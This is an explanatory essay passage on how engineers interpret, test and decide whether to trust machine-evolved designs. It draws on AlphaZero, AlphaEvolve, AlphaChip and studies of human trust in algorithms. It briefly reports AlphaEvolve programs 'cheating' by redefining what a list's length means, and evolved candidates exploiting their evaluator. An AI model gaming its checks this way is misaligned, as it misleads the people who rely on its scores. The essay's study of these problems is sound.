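A rule like the one for the truss is a power law, in which one quantity multiplied by some power of another stays constant. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so ordinary curve fitting can find it. For the truss, the fit gave a constant of 402.2.

The truss is simple enough to check with algebra. If both bars are under the same stress S (in megapascals), the volume V (in litres) depends on the height y (in metres) as follows:

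S × V = 400/y + 100y

As the truss gets taller, the first term falls because steeper bars carry less force, and the second rises because the bars get longer. Their sum is smallest at a height of 2 metres, where it is exactly 400. At 3 metres it is 433, which matches the exception in the table.

Few real designs allow such a neat derivation, so researchers have automated the search for formulas. *An Interactive Knowledge-based Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm Framework for Practical Optimization Problems* (2022) describes how researchers moved from power laws to genetic programming, which can also find rules that contain sums and differences. Bandaru and Deb, in *A Dimensionally-Aware Genetic Programming Architecture for Automated Innovization*, account for physical units, which helps avoid formulas that add a stress to a volume. A long enough formula can fit almost any set of designs,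 so the engineer should prefer a short one and check it on designs that weren't used to fit it.

The next step is to draw a clean design from the explanation alone and score it, as the Colorado battery group did with its regular hexagons. If the clean design scores worse than the evolved one, the difference is a rough measure of what the explanation leaves out. For example, if an evolved amplifier is 10 percentage points more efficient than a conventional one and the clean version is 7 points more efficient, the explanation accounts for about 70% of the gain. The engineer can then decide whether explaining the rest is worth more work.

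### Making the search produce readable designs

Engineers can avoid some of this work by asking for a readable design from the start. One way is to penalize complexity in the score, for example by counting parts or lines of code. Saha and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on how the engineer defines and weights complexity, and that the right weight is hard to find. A weight that is too light has no effect, while one that is too heavy makes the search return a simple design that doesn't work. Treating complexity as a separate objective removes the need for a weight and shows how much each simplification reduces performance.

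Another way is to restrict the building blocks. *A General-Purpose Schematic-Layout Co-Optimization Platform for RFIC Design* describes software that uses Bayesian optimisation to adjust a circuit and the dimensions of its layout together. A low-noise amplifier built with it works from 12 to 28 gigahertz and has a measured gain of 17.1 decibels. Such restrictions keep a design manufacturable and shrink the search, but they can also rule out the unconventional layouts that make these searches attractive.

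The University of Waterloo's *Automated design framework delivers a GaN power amplifier linearized over 1 GHz* (2026) describes software that evolves a graph of the circuit, changing both its connections and its component values, and then converts the graph into a layout. The search does not start from a fixed template, but an engineer can still read the result as a circuit diagram. The group used the software to build a 10-watt amplifier for 3.2 to 4.3 gigahertz.

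Evolving a program instead of a shape can also help. If a program places a hole every 60 degrees, the regular spacing is explicit in the code, while it would be hard to see in a list of coordinates. But evolved programs accumulate unnecessary code, like the redundant rotation commands in the ST5 antenna's program, so they usually need a complexity penalty too.

### Amplifiers with an adjustable style

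Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, which helped to develop the pixel method, has since built software that lets the engineer set the style of a design, from "classical" to "non-intuitive". Zhou, Karahan and colleagues (2026) presented this work at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference as *AI-Enabled End-to-End Design in RFICs*. The software designs low-noise amplifiers, which strengthen a faint incoming signal while adding as little noise as possible. Given a specification, it chooses the architecture and the circuit, and produces the layout.

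The published summary gives no measured difference in performance between the styles, so it does not show how much performance an engineer would lose by choosing a classical layout. A fair test would be to design the same amplifier in both styles, with the same chip area and number of simulations, and measure several chips of each. The loss may be small for some circuits. If many layouts give nearly the same response, one of them may be understandable to an engineer, although a search will not necessarily find it.

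### How mathematicians interpret AlphaEvolve's programs

People can read programs only up to a certain length. AlphaEvolve can generate tens of thousands of programs in a run, and they are often thousands of lines long. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how 11 mathematicians dealt with this. They were faculty members and senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, and some rarely wrote code. Over three months, they ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. For the paper, researchers at Google DeepMind interviewed the mathematicians and studied their messages and usage logs.

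The mathematicians mostly judged progress without reading the code. They looked at the chart of scores, where tiny gains could be due to chance or rounding and a large jump suggested a new strategy. They also looked at what a program had constructed, such as a set of points, and at pictures of it. The interface's summaries, written by a language model, were vague but helped them choose which programs to examine more closely. One participant let a search continue in case a simpler solution appeared. Another went back through a promising branch to find the idea behind it.

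Participants still misread some results. One said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". In one case the program had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Another participant could not tell whether a good result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Participants also lost track of how their many similar experiments differed, making it harder to tell which change caused an improvement.

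Several papers came out of the project, so some of the mathematicians did find ideas they could use. But the study did not measure how often their interpretations were right, and Google DeepMind was evaluating its own product. Looking at pictures may also be less useful for some engineering problems. A mathematician can notice symmetry in a set of points, but Hashemi, who has looked at radio layouts for decades, still can't say why the evolved ones work.

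### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People may be able to learn from a machine even when nobody can put the lesson into words. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many familiar human ideas were found in its neural network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for ideas that people did not already have, and an attempt to teach them to four grandmasters.

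They found and filtered the ideas in four steps:

1. They collected positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. These positions probably depend on something the program learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they recorded the network's internal activity along the line of play that AlphaZero chose and along worse lines. They then looked for a short set of weights that gave the chosen line a higher total than the worse lines at every move. Each such set was a candidate concept.
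3. They tested whether a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They removed another 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could describe them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidate concepts survived. The four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each first solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

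| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because the variation in gains across concepts implies at least 0.3. The gain is still large compared with 0.3, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

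The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the four grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. They did run such a comparison on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when it trained on random positions than on examples of one concept. The grandmasters' solutions also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's moves.

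The study is good evidence that people can learn some machine knowledge, at least those already among the best in the world. It is weaker evidence that they can explain it, because the grandmasters learned from examples, and when Schut and colleagues tried to describe one of the concepts in words, they warned that their description might not capture it fully. An engineer might similarly develop a feel for good evolved layouts by studying many of them, without being able to tell a safety inspector why one works.

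### Testing an explanation

An explanation that someone thinks of after seeing a design can fit everything known about it and still be false. A second example from Deb and Srinivasan shows how easily this happens. In *Innovization*, the 2006 version of their work, they searched for brakes made of ring-shaped discs, aiming for low weight and a short stopping time. For most of the best designs, stopping time multiplied by total braking area was constant. An engineer could easily explain this by saying that more area produces more friction, so doubling the area halves the stopping time.

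Now suppose she widens the rings by increasing their outer radius from 100 to 110 millimetres while keeping their inner radius at 80. This adds 58% to their area, so her explanation predicts that the brake will stop the load in 37% less time. The formula used to score the brakes gives a reduction of only about 6%, because it calculates the braking effect from the force pressing the discs together, the number of surfaces and the rings' average radius, but not directly from their area.

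The rule held because most of the best designs had rings exactly 20 millimetres wide, the minimum allowed. With the width fixed, adding surfaces or increasing the radius raised area and braking effect together. The designs with wider rings were exceptions. Deb and Srinivasan traced them to the upper limit on the inner radius by raising that limit from 80 millimetres to 85 and 90 and repeating the search.

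An explanation should therefore predict how an altered design will behave before anyone measures it. The test can go as follows:

1. Write down the explanation and at least one rival.
2. Choose a change to the design for which they predict different results.
3. Record each prediction as a number with a margin of error.
4. Make the change, score the new design and compare.
5. Repeat with other changes, including one that should make the design worse and one that should make no difference.

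An explanation is less likely to pass the test by luck if it predicts how much each change will help or hurt. If it predicts only the direction, coin tosses would get five changes in a row right about 3% of the time, so with enough explanations to choose from, one of them will probably pass by luck.

One of the chess puzzles is a good example of testing an explanation. AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, retreats the bishop and later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Schut and colleagues say the sacrifice works because the pawn's advance leaves Black's king exposed. If so, the sacrifice should fail when the pawn has not moved, and their analysis shows that White is losing in that case.

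Explanations written by a language model need the same test, since a model can describe a false mechanism as fluently as a true one. A vague summary, like some of those in the AlphaEvolve study, may not predict anything definite enough to check. One way to test a more specific explanation is to ask an engineer to use it to predict the altered designs' scores, which she has not seen. A second engineer makes the same predictions from only the original designs and their scores. If both do equally well, the explanation has not improved the predictions. A surrogate model may predict better than either engineer, but it does not give anyone a reason they can apply to a different kind of design.

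Most of these tests can be run cheaply in simulation, but they then show only that the engineer understands the simulated design. If the simulator leaves out lithium plating, for instance, an explanation of slow ageing could pass every simulated test and fail on a real cell. The engineer should therefore build and measure at least one of the altered designs.

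## Deciding whether to use a design that no one can explain

Some designs pass their tests even though no one can explain how they work. When people decide whether to use such designs, they sometimes reject good ones and sometimes accept bad ones. Psychologists have documented these errors mostly in decisions about forecasts, advice and research ideas, but a few recent experiments use engineering designs.

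### Why people turn down good proposals

*From Metrics to Meaning* (Walton, Evans and colleagues) reports that engineers who avoid automated design algorithms say they do not trust them and want to stay closely involved in designing. One source of distrust is seeing a machine make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five studies in which about 2,400 people predicted either how well business students would do or how many air passengers each US state would have. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants first saw how the model had done, how a person (usually themselves) had done, both or neither, and then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their cash bonus.

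The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about air passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Those who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing a person's larger errors did not put participants off the person in the same way.

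Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them a figure of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People who thought the figure came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. In another experiment, 88% preferred to stake a bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than a stranger's, and 66% preferred it to their own.

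The two results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. In the earlier studies too, people who had no experience with the model tended to prefer it or have no preference. People seem to trust an algorithm at first but quickly lose that trust after seeing it make mistakes.

An engineer who runs a design search sees many failures, including broken candidates and scores that come from exploiting the evaluator, so the aversion result probably applies better to her. In *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025), a professional advertising designer similarly lost all trust in a scoring program when it gave a high mark to an exploding Earth in a campaign aimed at women. That reaction was sensible because the designer had to take the program's scores on trust. But an engineer can measure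 the finished design, and the bad designs from the same search don't affect its measured performance.

Expertise does not reliably help. Logg and colleagues asked 70 US national security professionals to make forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes an experiment in which radiologists rated advice on chest X-rays lower when it was labelled as AI-written, although human experts had written all of it. Physicians with less experience of the task did not rate the AI-labelled advice lower.

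### Novelty as a handicap

People can also reject an idea because it is new, whoever or whatever produced it. In *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) had 140 students write an essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that every problem has several. The students then rated an idea for a running shoe that adjusts the thickness of its fabric to cool the foot. Those who had argued for one solution rated the idea's creativity at 5.06 out of 7, and the others rated it at 5.76. The two groups said they liked creativity equally, but a test of reaction times showed that those who had argued for one solution associated it more strongly with unpleasant words.

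This is weak evidence for a claim about engineers. The students rated only one idea, nobody asked them to invest in it, and they could give it a low creativity rating without rejecting it.

Research funding provides better evidence. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 accomplished researchers, 15 to each, and hid everyone's names. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its subject keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. In their main estimate, moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.7 points out of 10. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little extra novelty raised the scores of more ordinary ones.

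Nobody knows how good the proposals were, and Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel research is worse on average, so the reviewers may have been right. We are equally unsure about strange designs from a search, and many of them are bad. But an engineer can usually test one in weeks with a prototype, while it may take years to learn whether a research proposal was good.

In the same study, reviewers who worked closest to a proposal's subject scored it about a point lower than the most distant reviewers did, apparently because they saw more of its faults. They also seemed better at telling good proposals apart. A company should therefore want specialists to review an evolved design, but it should compare their scores with those they give conventional designs.

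### What happens when engineers see the design

The experiment closest to an engineer's real decision comes from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students to choose the best of 2, 8 or 16 drones. Of these students, 127 were from a mechanical engineering course and 29 flew drones. They knew that an AI system had designed the drones and that a simulator had tested them. They made each choice with only a three-dimensional picture, with only performance figures, and with both.

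The students chose best when they saw only the numbers, and adding the picture made their choices worse. In the problem with two drones, 155 students picked the better but odd-looking one from its numbers, and 55 of them switched to the conventional one once they also saw what the odd-looking one looked like. One student wrote that a different drone had the best statistics but "I don't think it would actually work in real life".

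That student may have had a point. "Best" in this experiment means best according to the simulator. One of the briefs asked for a drone that stays steady in a crosswind, but none of the seven figures on display measured that. Some students argued, reasonably, that a lopsided drone would need special parts and be harder to maintain. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures may have conveyed real information, and that students lack the experience of working engineers. The experiment shows that appearance changes engineering choices even when the figures are available, but not how many of those changes were mistakes.

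People can also be too trusting. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the model that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Participants also trusted language models more than human advisers.

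A design agent that can argue for its design may therefore persuade an engineer who would have rejected the drawing alone. Together, these experiments give good reason to expect engineers to make both errors. We can't use them to estimate how often engineers make either one, because most participants were students or members of the public and few had anything at stake beyond a small bonus.

### Move 37 and the game that followed

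In a well-documented case, experts at the board game Go misjudged a move chosen by a machine. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play at that stage. One commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human player choosing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply and lost the game. Professionals came to admire the move.

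Two games later, Lee played a brilliant move of his own, and AlphaGo misjudged the position. It followed with several moves that looked like blunders to the commentators. This time they were blunders, and AlphaGo lost. The same experts had found both sets of moves bizarre, so they couldn't tell from their surprise which were good and had to see how the game went. Go is a gentle setting for such mistakes because they harm no one but the players.

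### The dispute over AlphaChip

There was a longer argument over chip design, and the critics did much more than say that the results looked wrong. A chip contains large blocks of memory, and engineers spend weeks deciding where to put them. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program could do it in under six hours. The program used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. Each action placed one block, and the reward depended on estimated wire length and crowding. The team claimed that the layouts were as good as or better than those of human experts on every important measure. Google used the method for its TPU chips and later named it AlphaChip.

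Critics raised several objections:

- **Baselines.** Google had compared its program with human designers and academic software. A group that included Google researchers argued in 2022 that simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about keeping them, did better when someone set it up well.
- **Data.** The TPU designs were secret, and Google had blurred the published pictures of them. Nobody outside could repeat the main experiment.
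- **Undisclosed help.** Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California San Diego found that Google's released code started from positions that a commercial tool had produced, which the paper had not mentioned.

Kahng wrote a favourable commentary for *Nature* when the paper came out but later retracted it. In 2023 his group published its own tests, in which simulated annealing and a commercial tool usually beat Google's code. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who had joined the software company Synopsys, collected the criticisms and argued that the paper's claims did not hold up.

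Google replied that Kahng's group had not tested Google's method, because it had skipped the step of first training the program on earlier chips. Google said the group had also used a twentieth as many processes to collect training data, stopped training too early and worked with older chip technology. According to Google, the method used the commercial tool's positions only to group small components and worked as well without them. Google also pointed out that Markov's employer sells competing software. *Nature*'s editors investigated and in September 2024 let the paper stand, with an addendum from its authors. Google released a version of the program that had already been trained on 20 TPU blocks, and reported using AlphaChip in three generations of TPUs. Both sides published long defences late that year and still disagreed.

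There is good public evidence that AlphaChip produces layouts that go into working commercial chips. It is not yet clear whether it beats the best alternatives. Settling that would require comparing them on the same modern chip blocks, with every method properly set up and given equal computing time.

This dispute helps show how a proper demand for evidence differs from dismissal. A person who dismisses a design cannot name a result that would change their mind. Kahng's group said what evidence it wanted, ran the comparison it could and published its scripts, so Google could identify what it thought was wrong with them. Google's complaint about the missing practice was equally specific. Both sides have financial interests, which are a reason to check the work carefully but not evidence that either side is wrong.

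The argument is also about a method, whereas a manager usually has to decide about one design. Google could put a particular layout through the standard checks for timing, power and manufacturability, and use it if it passed, without knowing whether simulated annealing would have found a better one.

### Should an explanation be a condition?

The case for refusing unexplained designs is strongest where one failure would kill people or could not be undone. An engineer who does not know how a design works has less idea which conditions to test. *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation* (2026) describes a case study in which software produced more than 80 versions of a small satellite's frame. It points out that users with a limited understanding of how the software itself reaches its results have fewer ways to check the quality of those results.

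A second argument concerns responsibility. In many countries, a licensed engineer has to sign the plans for a bridge and answers for them personally. Saying that the design passed its tests may not be an adequate answer if the bridge falls and nobody can say which tests mattered. Legal claims can also make it expensive to use a design that no one understands. A 2024 European Union directive on product liability allows courts to presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but the product's complexity makes it too hard for the injured person to prove.

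On the other side, some medicines, like duralumin, were used before anyone could explain why they worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out its main mechanism in 1971, and drug regulators still ask for evidence that a medicine is safe and effective without requiring an explanation of how it works. Explanations can also be wrong, and a convincing false one does more harm than none if a company relies on it to skip a test. Refusing to use an unexplained design also harms people, though they are harder to identify, if the conventional design kept in service fails more often than the new one would have.

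Much of this disagreement depends on whether tests can show that a design fails as rarely as the job requires. If they can, as with an amplifier that a factory can measure by the thousand, requiring an explanation adds little safety. Otherwise, engineers must also rely on some understanding of how the design works.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation shows how large that gap can be. Under US rules for airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration interprets in its guidance as about once in a billion flight hours. No single fault may cause such a failure. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

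Manufacturers therefore have to analyse how each system can fail and what would follow, but not explain why a part has its particular shape. The rules accept calculations of a structure's strength only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise the manufacturer has to test the structure under load. An evolved bracket with an unfamiliar shape would face more testing than a conventional one, but its shape would not disqualify it. In general, it would have to survive one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

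Fatigue is harder because the manufacturer has to work out where cracks are likely to start and how they will grow, so that airlines can inspect those places. This requires a partial explanation of the bracket, covering how it carries its load and where it is weakest.

Software faces the strictest demands. Under DO-178C, the industry standard that regulators accept, developers of the most critical programs have to trace every piece of code to a requirement and show that their tests exercise it thoroughly. An evolved program full of redundant commands would fail until somebody removed them. Europe's aviation regulator has published guidance on machine learning that includes objectives for explainability, but these are aimed at systems that use a trained model in operation, not at a fixed metal part that software designed.

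Engineers can sometimes use an opaque design in a critical system by limiting what it can do. For example, a simple, well-understood monitor can switch from an opaque controller to a conventional one when a reading leaves its safe range. The safety analysis then depends mainly on the monitor and the conventional controller.

### How many tests a design should pass

For less extreme risks, a short calculation gives a better answer than a general attitude to opacity. Suppose that a company has 1,000 unexplained designs with high scores and that 10% of them are genuine, meaning that they would work in use. A test passes 90% of genuine designs and 5% of false ones. After k independent tests, the chance that a design which has passed them all is genuine is

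P = (0.1 × 0.9^k) / (0.1 × 0.9^k + 0.9 × 0.05^k)

One test passes 90 of the 100 genuine designs and 45 of the 900 false ones, so the probability that a design that passes is genuine is P = 90/135, or 67%. A second test leaves 81 genuine designs and about two false ones, which raises P to 97%.

Whether 97% is enough depends on the stakes. If a success gains G and a failure costs L, using the design pays on average when

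P > L / (L + G)

If a failure loses 20 times what a success gains, the threshold is 20/21, or just over 95%. A design needs two passes to reach it. The table counts the gain from one success as 1 and leaves out the cost of testing.

| Passes required | Genuine designs accepted | False designs accepted | Chance that an accepted design is genuine | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% | −17,900 |
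| 1 | 90 | 45 | 67% | −810 |
| 2 | 81 | 2.25 | 97% | +36 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 0.11 | 99.85% | +71 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 0.006 | 99.99% | +65 |

Two passes are the minimum, but requiring a third nearly doubles the gain, because the harm from just two false designs cancels the benefit of 45 successes. Requiring a fourth reduces the gain, because hardly any false designs remain by then and the extra test mostly rejects genuine ones. Accepting any design that passed two tests out of three would also be risky. The company would keep 97 genuine designs but also six or seven false ones, and the chance that an accepted design is genuine would drop to about 94%, just below the threshold.

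The result depends heavily on the starting share. If only 1% of the high scorers were genuine, two passes would give 77% and the company would need a third. Even if half were genuine, one pass would give 94.7%, just short of the target.

It is far more sensitive to the assumption that the tests are independent. Suppose that half of the 45 false designs that pass the first test do so because of a flaw that the second test shares, such as a simulator and a bench test that both leave out cold weather. Those designs will certainly pass the second test too. About 24 false designs then remain alongside the 81 genuine ones, and the chance falls from 97% to 77%. A third test with the same flaw would lower the chance slightly, to 76%, because it would reject some of the genuine designs and almost none of the false ones. With these stakes, two passes are no longer enough once about 4% of the first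 test's false passes come from a flaw that the second test shares.

Few companies could show that their tests overlap that little. An engineer with money for one more test should therefore usually choose the one that differs most from those already done, even if it is less accurate. An explanation can count as such a test if it correctly predicts how altered versions of the design will behave. Without an explanation, the engineer has one less piece of evidence, which other evidence can often replace.

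### A procedure for the decision

The following steps guard against both errors.

1. **Record the acceptance criteria before anyone sees the design.** They should state the required performance, the tests, the number of passes and the costs behind the threshold. Otherwise people can raise the bar for a design they dislike or lower it for one they admire. The criteria also have to cover the whole job. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes language agents that prepare problems for software that decides where a part needs material. The numerical certificate for a finished part covers the stated problem but not stress, fatigue or manufacturing. The software had also used a finer grid than the specification that the engineer had accepted, so someone should check that the tested design and the approved one are the same.

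2. **Judge the results without knowing where the design came from.** In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), swapping the labels on human and AI versions of a literary text changed how often people chose a version by 13.7 percentage points. Engineers may be less susceptible with hard figures in front of them, but hiding the label costs nothing. Since an evolved shape can give away its origin, reviewers should first compare only the figures, with a conventional design among the candidates. They should look at the shape afterwards and turn any misgiving into a test. "It looks unstable" becomes a measurement in a crosswind.

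3. **Commit in stages.** A small trial that the company can reverse has a lower threshold than a full launch. If a failed trial costs only as much as a successful one gains, the threshold is 50%, and a design with one pass qualifies. The trial then supplies evidence for the next stage. Engineers often want to alter a design before they accept it, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) finds that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its forecasts a little. An altered design is a new design, however, and has to pass the tests again.

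4. **Monitor the design in use, and decide beforehand what would lead to its withdrawal.** The limit should take account of how often the conventional design fails. If that is 2% of units a year, a single failure among 1,000 new units is no reason to abandon them, although people who have just seen a machine err may want to. Where one failure could kill someone, one may be enough. Monitoring also provides the feedback without which Jones and colleagues' participants kept following bad advice.

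5. **Log every rejection with its reason, and retest a sample.** Accepted designs that fail attract attention, while rejected designs that would have worked leave no trace. In the example above, about one in six of the designs that passed the first test and failed the second is genuine, compared with one in 87 of those that failed the first. Most retests should therefore go to the near misses, with a few chosen at random to estimate how many good designs the first test is losing. Designs that somebody turned down on sight belong in the sample too. If appearance says nothing about quality, one in ten of them would have worked, and if the retests find far fewer, the engineers' eye for a bad design deserves more weight next time.
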